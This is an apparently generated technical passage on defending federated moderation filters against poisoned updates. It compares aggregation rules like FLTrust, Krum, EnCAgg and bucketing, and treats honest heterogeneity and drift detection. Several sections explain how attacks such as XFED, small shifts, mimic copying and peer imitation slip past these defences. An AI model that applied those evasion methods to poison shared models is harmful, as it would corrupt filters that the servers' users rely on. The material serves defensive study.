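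FLTrust can tolerate a hostile majority because it compares updates with a reference that contributors don't control. Using FLTrust with fewer than 100 trusted examples, Cao and colleagues kept the error rate on a version of MNIST at 4%, even when 60% of contributors were hostile and had designed their attack against FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error rate without any attack. An attack tailored to Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

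The trusted data must resemble the contributors' data. Suppose the trusted posts contain no coin scams and the trusted update changes 100 other weights by 0.1 each. An attacker can copy that update and also lower the weight of "double your coins" by 0.5. The attacker's update still gets a trust score of 0.89, because the two updates change the other 100 weights identically. A coordinator therefore needs to add new kinds of harmful posts to the trusted set as they appear.

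*XFED* objects that a trusted dataset violates federated learning's design principle that the server stores no client data. The objection matters for private messages but matters little for a social network's filter, because a coordinator can collect and label a hundred public posts itself.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a trusted direction, but pulls each update towards it instead of giving disagreeing updates less weight. The pull is stronger when the angle between the update and the trusted direction is larger. This preserves some of what unusual contributors have learned. A companion method builds the direction from past updates and relies on contributors to adjust their own updates, a step that a hostile contributor can skip.

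The table shows the result of applying each rule to the ten updates. The FLTrust result assumes that the coordinator's own update is 0.9. With only one parameter, an update's direction is only its sign, so FLTrust returns 0.9.

| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.7 | Hostile share it tolerates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.20 | 0.94 | None | Lowest |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 | Under half | Sorting every parameter |
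| Trimmed mean, $b = 2$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Up to $b$ of $n$, with $b$ under half of $n$ | Sorting, and guessing $b$ |
| Krum, $f = 2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | $f$ of $n$, with $2f + 2 < n$ | Comparing all pairs, and losing most updates |
| Geometric median | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 | Under half the weight | About three times the communication |
| Clipping, $C = 1.5$ | 0.50 | 0.94 | No fixed limit, but harm grows with the share | Choosing $C$ |
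| FLTrust | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% in its own tests | Trusted examples, and extra training every round |

### Small errors that add up over rounds

A shortfall of 0.05 is small, but attackers can cause it in every round. Suppose honest updates correct a tenth of a weight's remaining error per round, while attackers subtract 0.05. These changes cancel out when the error reaches 0.5, so a weight that should be 1.1 settles at 0.6, and the filter misses the coin scam. If no honest server has posts containing the phrase, nothing counteracts the attackers, and the weight falls by 1.0 in 20 rounds.

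Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History*, prove that attackers can coordinate small pushes over time and eventually derail training, even if the rule limits their influence in every single round. As a remedy, each contributor sends a running average of its updates:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, u_t$$

Honest contributors' random errors partly cancel from one round to the next, but an attacker's steady push does not. If the errors are independent and $\beta = 0.9$, the spread of honest contributions shrinks to $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$, or 23%, of its original size. Attackers who have to stay within that spread can then push less than a quarter as hard. In the example, the weight would settle about 0.11 below its proper value instead of 0.5.

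They combine this with clipping around the previous result. If last round's combined update was 1.0 and the coordinator limits each contribution to within 0.3 of it, an attacker's −10 counts as 0.7. The ten updates then average 0.94, compared with 0.5 when clipping at 1.5 around zero.

The method depends on the same contributors taking part repeatedly, so it suits a group of ten servers much better than phones that take part once. Running averages also don't remove lasting differences between honest contributors, such as different moderation standards, so attackers can still pass off harmful updates as differences of this kind.

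### Filters that score contributors

A coordinator can also try to identify attackers and give their updates less weight. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) describes FoolsGold as reweighting contributors by how similar the directions of their past updates are. The method assumes that fake accounts with a common goal send more similar updates than honest contributors do. It has little similarity to detect when there is only one attacker, and it can mistake honest contributors with nearly identical data for attackers.

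*FLAME* (2021) groups updates by direction and keeps the largest group, on the assumption that most contributors are honest. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that is still present.

*XFED* shows how attackers get around these filters. The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, when 20% of contributors were hostile. Accuracy without an attack was 93% to 95%.

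| Defence | Min-Max | *PoisonedFL* | *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.1 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Median | 11.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| FoolsGold | 3.6 | 3.4 | 36.1 |
| FLAME | 34.1 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 8.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

FoolsGold worked well against Min-Max, in which the attackers send the same or nearly the same update. It lost ten times as much accuracy to *XFED*, in which each hostile device calculates a different update from its own data. FoolsGold also did poorly with few attackers, improved as their number grew and then got worse again. The median and Multi-Krum were never the best defence in this table, but they never lost more than 12.5 points. A coordinator who doesn't know what attack to expect may prefer them to a filter that stops two attacks almost completely but fails badly against a third.

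*FLDetector* (2022) predicts each contributor's next update from that contributor's earlier updates and the recent changes in the shared model, and flags contributors whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This catches erratic attackers. An attacker that pushes in a constant direction from the start is harder to detect because its updates are more consistent, and one that behaves honestly for a while can build up a good record before attacking.

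### Attackers who switch between honest and hostile updates

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight rules against attackers who decide in every round whether to poison. Such attackers can gain trust in the rounds when they don't poison. They also make the share of bad updates vary from round to round, which is a problem for any rule that assumes a fixed number of attackers.

The EnCAgg rule requires the coordinator to know of at least two contributors who are certainly honest. It reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates differ most. The distance between two updates from these trusted contributors determines how close updates must be to form a group. The coordinator keeps the group that contains the trusted updates and discards the others. In a second pass, a small neural network places artificial points around the edge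 of the group so that honest updates slightly outside it can join. The coordinator averages the real updates in the final group with equal weights, so contributors gain nothing by overstating how much data they have.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 with 20 contributors. "Small shifts" is the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. FLGuardian is another method that groups updates layer by layer.

| Rule | No attack | Small shifts, 10% hostile | Min-Max, 10% hostile | Small shifts, 60% hostile |
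|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% | 16.7% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

The trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging, and two attackers among 20 contributors more than halved its accuracy. Krum lost little accuracy, although it was the worst of three rules in the earlier test of small shifts, where 20% of contributors were hostile. The ranking of rules therefore depends heavily on the setting. Rules that assume an honest majority all failed when 60% of contributors were hostile. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, and it kept 79.4% accuracy against a third attack, originally designed for news recommenders. Its accuracy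 under small shifts was 20.2%, far below what its inventors' results would suggest.

EnCAgg's results also need independent confirmation, since Zhang and colleagues ran the rival methods as well as their own. Because the hostile contributors didn't attack in every round, the share of poisoned updates was often lower than the stated 60%. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rule and hides changes in directions that the two numbers don't capture. EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy with 60% of contributors hostile, compared with 97.5% with 10% hostile. The artificial points seem to matter little, because removing them lowered performance by only about 0.1 points in a news recommendation test.

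That news test is closer to a text filter than the image tests are. It measures how often the recommender ranks an article the user clicked above one the user ignored, so guessing scores 50%. With no attack, plain averaging scored 65.2%, but Krum scored only 52.9% and the median 54.1%, probably because readers' interests differ so much. Switching from plain averaging to either method therefore lost 11 or 12 points, not much less than the 14 to 16 points plain averaging lost when 10% of contributors were hostile.

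### When the coordinator cannot see the updates

Most of these rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Suppose three servers want to send 0.4, 0.5 and −3.6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 7 for servers A and B, 2 for B and C, and 5 for A and C, the servers send

- A: 0.4 + 7 + 5 = 12.4
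- B: 0.5 − 7 + 2 = −4.5
- C: −3.6 − 2 − 5 = −10.6

The three messages add up to −2.7, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel. The coordinator learns the total but cannot tell that C's update was −3.6. Lu points out that the median, Krum and FoolsGold need readable updates, so they cannot run directly on a system like this.

The geometric median can be computed using only secure averages, because each step of its calculation is a weighted average. Each contributor calculates its distance from the current estimate and sets its weight accordingly, and the coordinator sees only totals. But a hostile contributor can report a false weight. Pillutla and colleagues assume that contributors may send any update but follow the averaging procedure faithfully. They write that if contributors can cheat in the procedure too, no rule built only from secure averages can be robust.

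Cryptographic proofs can partly close this gap. In *RoFL* (2021), each contributor locks in its update with a cryptographic commitment and proves that the update is within a size limit, without revealing anything else about it. *EIFFeL* (2021) splits each update into secret shares, which the other contributors and the coordinator use to together check the proof. They leave out any update that fails. EIFFeL can also enforce conditions other than size.

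With a limit of 1.5, neither attacker in the ten-update example could get −10 accepted. But both could prove that −1.5 is within the limit, and the average would again be 0.5. An update of 0.7 would also pass. A size proof therefore gives the same protection as clipping, and does not show that the contributor trained on honest labels. The proof has to cover every parameter, so computing time and traffic grow with the size of the model. This is much easier for a filter with a few thousand phrase weights than for a language model with millions of parameters.

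Lu proposes a form of encryption that lets the coordinator calculate one chosen quantity from encrypted updates. The coordinator uses it to measure how closely each layer of a contributor's model matches the direction of the current shared model, and removes outliers. However, Lu considers only reversed labels and random noise, which are far cruder attacks than small shifts or Min-Max.

A coordinator should therefore consider whether the updates need to be secret. Updates from a phone can reveal private messages. Hiding updates protects much less when they come from ten servers whose posts are already public, and it prevents the coordinator from using most of the available defences.

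### Guarantees for individual decisions

A limit on how far parameters can move doesn't tell an auditor whether attackers could have changed the verdict on a particular post. *FLCert* (2022) provides that kind of guarantee. It divides contributors into groups, trains a separate model for each group, and lets the models vote on every item. If each contributor belongs to one group, a hostile contributor can corrupt at most one vote. When the winning class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, up to $m$ hostile contributors cannot have changed the result as long as

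$$m < \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}$$

Suppose the ten servers form five pairs. If all five models call a post harmful, the decision is safe against two hostile servers. A four-to-one vote is safe against one hostile server, and a three-to-two vote has no guarantee. These guarantees hold for any updates the hostile servers might send.

The guarantee limits how much attackers can change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If none of the five pairs has seen the coin scam, all five models may pass it, and the wrong answer is certified against two attackers. The coordinator also has to train and run five filters, each based on only a fifth of the servers, which is a serious drawback for volunteers who share training because they have too few labels. Finally, the limit of two attackers is a limit of two accounts, so an attacker who can open accounts freely can exceed it by putting one in every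 group.

### Choosing a rule

Limits on accounts and on claimed numbers of examples are useful with every rule, because all of them weaken as the attacker's share grows.

| Situation | Suitable choice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A few known servers, readable updates, about 100 trusted posts | FLTrust | Attacks on content missing from the trusted posts |
| The same servers without trusted data | Running averages with clipping around the previous result | Attackers who hide among lasting differences between servers |
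| Contributors with very similar data, mainly a risk of broken or inflated updates | Median, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum | Small shifts that add up |
| At least two contributors certainly honest, possibly a hostile majority | EnCAgg | Corruption of a trusted contributor, and little independent testing |
| Millions of phones, very small hostile share | Clipping, then averaging | Backdoors planted slowly |
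| Cheap fake accounts | Stricter account checks, with FoolsGold as an addition | Fake accounts that send dissimilar updates |
| Updates that must remain secret | Clipping with size proofs | Any harmful update within the limit |
| Decisions that need a provable guarantee | Voting among separately trained groups | Lower accuracy, and several models to run |

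## Contributors who label differently for honest reasons

Most robust rules discount updates that differ from the rest, which protects a filter only if honest servers send similar updates. Suppose nine of the ten servers are English-speaking and the tenth is Welsh-speaking. The tenth server's moderators label posts with a Welsh insult as harmful, so it sends a change of 1.0 for that word's weight. The word never appears on the other nine servers, so they send 0. The plain average is 0.1, so the filter starts to learn the insult. The median and the trimmed mean are both 0, and Krum selects one of the nine updates of 0, so the filter never learns the word under these rules.

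Researchers call such honest differences in data or labelling standards heterogeneity, and attackers can use it to avoid detection. If an honest gaming server lowers the weight of "double your coins" in every round, a corrupt server can send the same change and look no more unusual than the gaming server.

### Robust rules without any attacker

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that robust rules can fail even when every contributor is honest. Suppose six servers label a mild swear word as harmful and send a change of 1, while four label it as acceptable and send −1. The average is 0.2, but the median, Krum and the geometric median all return 1, so the four servers' labels have no effect on the result.

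Karimireddy and colleagues tested plain averaging and the median on handwritten digits with 20 honest contributors. Each contributor held only some of the digits, and each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and the median 80.36%. They reported that scores below 90% meant the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss that.

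An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending anything false. In the attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call mimic, all hostile contributors copy the updates of one honest contributor. The coordinator cannot filter them out, because their updates are identical to a real participant's. If three hostile servers join the ten in the example and copy a tolerant one, seven servers send −1 and six send 1. The median moves from 1 to −1, while the plain average moves only from 0.2 to −0.08.

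### The error floor

A coordinator that receives an odd update cannot tell whether it came from an attacker or from a contributor with rare and valuable data. In the Welsh example, the right answer is 0.1 if the tenth server is honest and 0 if it is hostile. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a general limit. Let $\nabla f_j(w)$ be the gradient for honest contributor $j$, meaning the slope of its error with respect to each parameter when the shared parameters are $w$. Let $\nabla f(w)$ be the average over honest contributors, which is zero at the best shared parameters. If $\zeta^2$ is the most that honest contributors differ on average,

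$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} \lVert \nabla f_j(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

where $G$ is the set of honest contributors, and $\delta$ is the hostile share, then for any training method there are cases in which the expected value of $\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2$ stays above a constant times

$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Halving the hostile share halves this error floor, and doubling the typical distance between honest contributors quadruples it. Neither further training nor more labelled posts lower it. More posts did reduce the error in the earlier formulas for similar contributors, but they remove only chance differences between servers, not lasting ones such as one server being Welsh.

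An exception applies to models large enough to fit every honest contributor's data at once. At the best parameters of such a model, no honest contributor's data calls for any change, so honest updates grow more alike as training proceeds and hostile ones become easier to detect. The proof also requires the disagreement to be small relative to the average update, and this requirement gets stricter as the hostile share grows. A large language model may well be able to learn to recognize insults in both Welsh and English, but if two servers give the same post opposite labels, no single set of parameters can fit both. The exception is therefore more likely to help when contributors differ in language than when they differ in policy.

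### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose averaging out some of the differences between updates before applying a robust rule. In each round, the coordinator randomly divides the updates into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages.

When the six strict and four tolerant servers are grouped in buckets of two, each bucket's average is 1, 0 or −1. The median of these averages is 0 in about 95% of rounds and 1 in the rest. This is much closer to the true average of 0.2 than a constant 1. The table shows this method's accuracy on digits, where each contributor again held only some of the digits. In the copying attack, five of 25 contributors were hostile.

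| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, buckets of two | Copying attack | Copying attack, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Clipping around the previous result | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Clipping updates around the previous result worked almost as well without the buckets, because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend this kind of clipping for practical use, although the coordinator has to choose the clipping limit.

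Buckets also help attackers, because one hostile update spoils a whole bucket. If ten servers are paired, two hostile ones can spoil two of the five pairs, raising the hostile share from 20% to 40%, and three can spoil a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that no bucket size guarantees smaller differences in a particular round, since the shuffle may put similar updates together. Attackers can do the most damage in rounds where this happens. The paper's alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, averages each update with those most similar to it, and in its experiments this consistently gave a better estimate of the honest average.

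Neither method helps the Welsh server if the coordinator then takes the median. With buckets of two, one bucket averages 0.5 and four average 0, so the median is still 0. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the nine English-speaking servers are one another's nearest neighbours, so most mixed updates stay at 0. Buckets of five would give the correct 0.1, but a single attacker would then control half the buckets.

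### When plain averaging is safer

The error floor applies to attackers who can send anything. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker attacker who can falsify any number of labels but otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. In that setting, all contributors hold the same number of examples and have equal weight.

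A false label has a limited effect on an update. Suppose a simple filter gives a post containing "double your coins" a 70% probability of being harmful. Training moves the phrase's weight in proportion to the label minus this probability, so a correct label of 1 raises the weight by 0.3 of a step and a false label of 0 lowers it by 0.7. No label can move the weight by more than one step, because the label and the probability both lie between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues proved such a limit for a standard simple classifier and measured similarly limited effects in neural networks.

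Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average, and $\xi$ the greatest distance between an honest gradient and that average. If $g$ is the average of the honest gradients and $p$ that of the poisoned ones, plain averaging is off by

$$(1-\delta)\,g + \delta\,p - g = \delta\,(p-g)$$

which is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule can ignore a wild value of $p$, but it may also discard honest gradients, and the resulting error depends on how far apart those are. For hostile shares up to a third, no rule can guarantee an error below

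$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,\xi$$

in all cases. With one hostile server in ten, plain averaging guarantees an error of at most $0.1A$, while the best possible robust guarantee is $0.125\xi$. Plain averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is less than $1.25\xi$, that is, when the poisoned gradients are not much further out than the most unusual honest ones. When honest data are similar, $\xi$ is small and the robust rules have the advantage.

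Peng and colleagues tested this with ten contributors, one of them hostile. The table shows how accurately a small neural network classified digits when the hostile contributor relabelled none or all of its examples (0 as 9, 1 as 8 and so on). FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average. LFighter sorts updates into groups and discards the smaller, denser one.

| How digits are spread among contributors | False labels | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Clipping around the previous result | FABA | LFighter |
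|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly evenly | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Unevenly | None | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| Unevenly | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Very unevenly | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Very unevenly | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

With very uneven data, the trimmed mean scored over 14 points lower than plain averaging even when no labels were falsified. At the middle setting, however, LFighter beat plain averaging by 11 points under attack, so the paper's title overstates its results. The theory fits best when each contributor holds a single class. Moderation data are less divided than that, since even on the most toxic of the 50 Mastodon servers in the FedMod study, only 19.43% of posts were harmful. A coordinator should therefore test both kinds of rule on its own servers' data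 before choosing.

The result is also about average error, but a scammer cares about one phrase. In the first attack on the ten-server filter, false labels alone got the coin scam past plain averaging, so each server's weight still needs a cap.

A server operator can edit an update after training, so the assumption that attackers can only falsify labels is safer when users send only labels and the coordinator does all the training. When servers do train, clipping can limit the length of their updates, similar to the natural limit on updates trained on false labels. Clipping keeps at least part of every honest update, but it doesn't stop an attacker from choosing an update's direction.

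### Without a coordinator

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the result to peer-to-peer schemes. Their example of label poisoning is social media users who deliberately label harmful posts as safe. In a peer-to-peer scheme, each participant sees only its neighbours' models, and the hostile share among those neighbours can be much higher than in the whole network. For example, if one server in ten is hostile, it makes up 10% of the network but supplies a third of the models used by a neighbour that combines its own model with those of two peers.

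For robust rules of the kind analysed, the error depends on the highest hostile share in any honest participant's neighbourhood. For weighted averaging, it depends only on the hostile share in the whole network. A hostile model adds error to its neighbours' models, but averaging with honest participants elsewhere dilutes that error over later rounds.

Peng and colleagues tried three arrangements of ten participants, one of them hostile. Each participant held different classes of images. In the first arrangement, the hostile participant made up a ninth of some neighbourhoods, only slightly more than its share of the whole group. In the second, it sat between honest participants and cut them off from one another. In the third, honest participants formed a sparse chain and the hostile one made up a third of some neighbourhoods. Weighted averaging was the best method, or among the best, in all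 three. When participants in the sparse arrangement held similar data instead, robust rules did better.

This guarantee requires two-way links and weights that give every participant the same total influence. FedMod doesn't ensure either. Each server selects the peers most similar to itself, so a server that many others select has more influence than one that no others select.

### Different policies on Mastodon

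FedMod is still the most relevant test, because it used real posts from 50 servers in 17 languages. Zia and colleagues trained a multilingual language model with 172 million parameters on 128 labelled posts per server. The local filters' macro-F1 ranged from 0.36 on one cryptocurrency server to 0.76 on another server.

Servers choose peers by the overlap of their trending hashtags, measured the same way as the overlap between fake profiles. With two peers chosen this way, harmful-post detection scored 12.69% above local filters on average, compared with 9.52% for two random peers. The difference grew when every server used a stricter definition of harm (a Perspective score above 0.8 instead of 0.5), with gains of 21.81% for chosen peers and 10.90% for random ones.

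Perspective labelled every server's posts by the same standard, so these tests don't include real disagreement about harm. A second task came closer by predicting the content warnings that Mastodon users put on their own posts, since users disagree about which posts need one. Local filters scored only 0.53 on this task. Hashtag peers improved the score by 9.43%, to 0.58, and random peers improved it by 3.77%. Choosing similar peers also helped where people's standards varied, though 0.58 is still poor.

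Besides the reversed labels described earlier, Zia and colleagues simulated a milder difference in policy, which the table puts first:

| Policies in the simulation | Effect on servers that kept the original policy |
|---|---|
| Half the servers label only posts above 0.8 as harmful | Score falls by 2.73%, which could be chance ($p = 0.37$) |
| A quarter of the servers use opposite labels | Score falls by 8.21% but stays 4.68% above local filters |
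| Half the servers use opposite labels | Sharing becomes worse than working alone |

The first result is encouraging, since 68% of the servers that kept the original policy shared with at least one tolerant server. Strict and tolerant servers still agree about most posts. They would have more trouble sharing a filter if they disagreed about whole subjects, such as nudity or drugs, but Zia and colleagues didn't simulate that.

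None of these simulations included an attacker who adapts to FedMod. The servers with opposite labels didn't try to become anyone's peer or to hide what they were doing. Zia and colleagues leave malicious servers to future work and suggest reputation schemes and other ways of choosing peers.

### What each remedy gives an imitator

Grouping similar servers lets a Welsh server learn from other Welsh servers, but it also gives each group member more influence. A hostile server could use the target's trending hashtags until it ranks among the two servers most similar to the target. Suppose the target and its other peer both have a weight of 1.2 for "double your coins", while the hostile server has a weight of 0.2 because of its false labels. The average of the three is 0.87, so the scam passes. In an equal average of all ten servers, the weight would have been 1.1.

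A feature that Zia and colleagues added to save computation could make this harder for an attacker. Each server compares hashtags only with the five servers whose users its own users follow most, so an attacker would have to attract followers on the target server as well as copy its hashtags. With this feature, the score for harmful posts fell by 2.81%, a difference that could be chance.

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Horus, a system in which each contributor keeps its own model and shares only small adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product adjusts a layer's parameters. Horus uses adapters in the first and last layers because those layers behaved most consistently across contributors. The coordinator looks for adapters whose adjustments are unusually concentrated or scattered, discards the most suspicious, and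 gives more weight to the remaining adapters that follow the previous round's main direction.

With 20% of contributors hostile, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of image dataset, attack and level of unevenness. Its margins were often small, and on CIFAR10 its accuracy ranged from 33.7% to 57.4%. The suggested cut-off, the 95th percentile of suspicion scores, removes at most one of ten contributors per round, but two of the ten were hostile in these tests. Weighting by the previous direction also disadvantages a contributor with unusual data. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can imitate rare but honest data.

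In the ten-server example, any server that has labelled coin scams could add a private part of 0.25 to the poisoned shared weight of 0.95, and its filter would catch them again. A server that has never received the scam has nothing to correct the shared weight with. An imitator would therefore do the most harm to the servers that rely most on sharing.

The simplest remedy is for servers to share a common filter but set their own thresholds. A strict server could flag posts that score 0.9 or more, and a tolerant one only those that score at least 1.1. This creates no small group for an attacker to join, so an attacker gains nothing from imitation beyond its share of the common average. The strict server would still catch the coin scam at a weight of 0.95. But a threshold only adjusts strictness, so it cannot make the filter allow nudity and block insults, and it cannot help the Welsh server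 if the common filter gives the Welsh insult no weight.

| Remedy | Differences it suits | What an imitator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar servers | Language and subject | A larger share of the target group's average |
| Private part on a shared model | Different labels for the same content | Influence over content that the target has not labelled |
| Local thresholds | Strictness | Nothing beyond its share of the common average |

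Servers that differ only in strictness should therefore start with local thresholds. Servers that need language groups can limit an imitator's share by using more than two peers. In the coin-scam example, a target with five peers, one of them hostile, would have an average weight of 1.03 and still catch the scam.

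## Measuring drift and deciding when to retrain

A filter that works for all ten servers today can fail next year even without an attacker. Before retraining it, the coordinator needs to know what has changed, because new training data corrects only some kinds of drift.

### What can change

Let $x$ be a post and $y$ its correct label. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which describes how often each combination of post and label occurs. In one special case, covariate shift, the mix of posts changes but each post keeps its label, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. In another, label shift, harm becomes more or less common but harmful posts look the same as before, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. In the third case, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so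 the same words now deserve a different label. *FedDAA* (2025) calls these three virtual, label and real drift.

A filter can also start misclassifying posts when someone changes a component it depends on, even if the posts and their correct labels stay the same.

| What changes | Example on the ten servers | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Users start discussing a new game | New labelled posts, if errors rise |
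| How common harm is | A wave of spam ends | Perhaps a new threshold |
| What counts as harm | A nickname becomes an insult | Relabelling old posts, then retraining |
| A component beneath the filter | A supplier updates the language model that the filter uses | Retesting, and retraining if the test fails |

The "client drift" described in papers on federated learning is a different problem. During a round, training pulls each contributor's copy of the model towards that contributor's own data, so the copies move apart before the coordinator averages them. In the first coin-scam round, for example, nine servers raised the phrase's weight and the tenth didn't. That gap can appear in every round even if nobody's data changes, and retraining on newer posts does not remove it.

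### When harm becomes rarer

A filter can look broken when the share of harmful posts changes, even if it works exactly as before. For example, a filter might receive 100,000 posts, miss 5% of the harmful ones and flag 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harm is 5% of posts | Harm is 0.5% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 4,750 of 5,000 | 475 of 500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 950 of 95,000 | 995 of 99,500 |
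| Harmful share of flagged posts | 83% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 99.0% |

In general, if harm makes up a share $\pi$ of posts, the miss rate is $m$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, the harmful share of flagged posts is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

When harmful posts become rarer, wrongful removals go from a sixth of all removals to two thirds. Moderators who review flagged posts will conclude that the filter has got worse, even though its accuracy has risen slightly. Retraining on newer posts would not necessarily help, since the filter's two error rates haven't changed. The coordinator could instead raise the threshold, but the filter would then miss more harmful posts.

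If both error rates really are constant, the coordinator can work out the new share of harm without labelling anything. The filter flags a share $q = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$ of all posts, so

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

Here $q$ falls from 5.7% to 1.47%, which gives $\pi = 0.0047/0.94 = 0.5\%$. But $q$ also falls when users switch to insults the filter doesn't detect. A drop in flagged posts can therefore mean either less harm or more undetected harm, and we can only tell which by labeling posts.

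### Comparing old and new inputs

The easiest tests to run compare recent posts with older ones and need no labels. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) lists three common measures: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the chi-square test and the Wasserstein distance. The chi-square test suits categories, such as a post's language, and the other two suit numbers, such as its length or score.

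To run the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a feature such as post length, the coordinator calculates the shares of old and new posts that fall below each possible value and takes the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the largest gap is 0.15, at 50 characters, where 40% of last month's posts and 55% of this week's are shorter. With 1,000 posts in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above 0.06 only about 5% of the time, so the test signals a change. With 100 posts in each, that threshold rises to 0.19, and the test doesn't signal a change. With a million in each, it falls to 0.002, and the test will signal changes too small to matter.

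Even a large change in the inputs may be harmless. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of the 428 input features in a set of card transactions had shifted between the first and second half ($p < 0.001$), when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Yet fraud detection did not get consistently worse. A harmful change can also leave the inputs looking much the same. When a nickname becomes an insult, people may use it about as often as before, in posts of the same length, so tests of the inputs could miss the change that matters most.

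Regular cycles in the data cause false alarms too. *FLAME* (2024), a study of drift in federated learning unrelated to the robust rule of the same name, warns that a sliding-window Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives many false positives when data are periodic and the window is large. A coordinator should therefore compare Saturday's data with data from earlier Saturdays, not from the preceding Friday.

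### Tracking errors on fresh labels

A more direct test is to label a random sample of recent posts and count the filter's errors. The sample must include posts that the filter passed, because a review of only flagged posts finds false alarms but no misses.

Harmful posts are rare, so the filter's miss rate is hard to measure from a random sample. In the ten-server example, 7.5% of posts are harmful, so a daily sample of 200 contains about 15. The filter would miss one or two of them at a 10% miss rate and three at 20%. One day's sample is too small to distinguish these rates. With 200 harmful posts, the usual 95% ranges would be about 6% to 14% and 14% to 26%, just enough to tell the rates apart. Collecting 200 harmful posts takes about 2,700 random labels. If only 0.5% of posts were harmful, it would take 40,000.

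The coordinator can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from posts just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the miss rate. It still needs to sample some posts with very low scores, because posts with a new insult may score close to zero.

### A change detector step by step

A coordinator who compares this week with last week has to guess how fast things change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the period automatically. It keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for each error and 0 for each correct decision. Whenever a new result arrives, ADWIN considers the possible ways to split the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it signals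 a change and discards the older results. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

In the detector's basic form, a split into $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer results signals a change if the error rates differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where a smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms. With $\delta = 0.002$ and 500 results on each side, the error rate has to change by 17 percentage points. With 5,000 on each side, a change of 6 points is enough.

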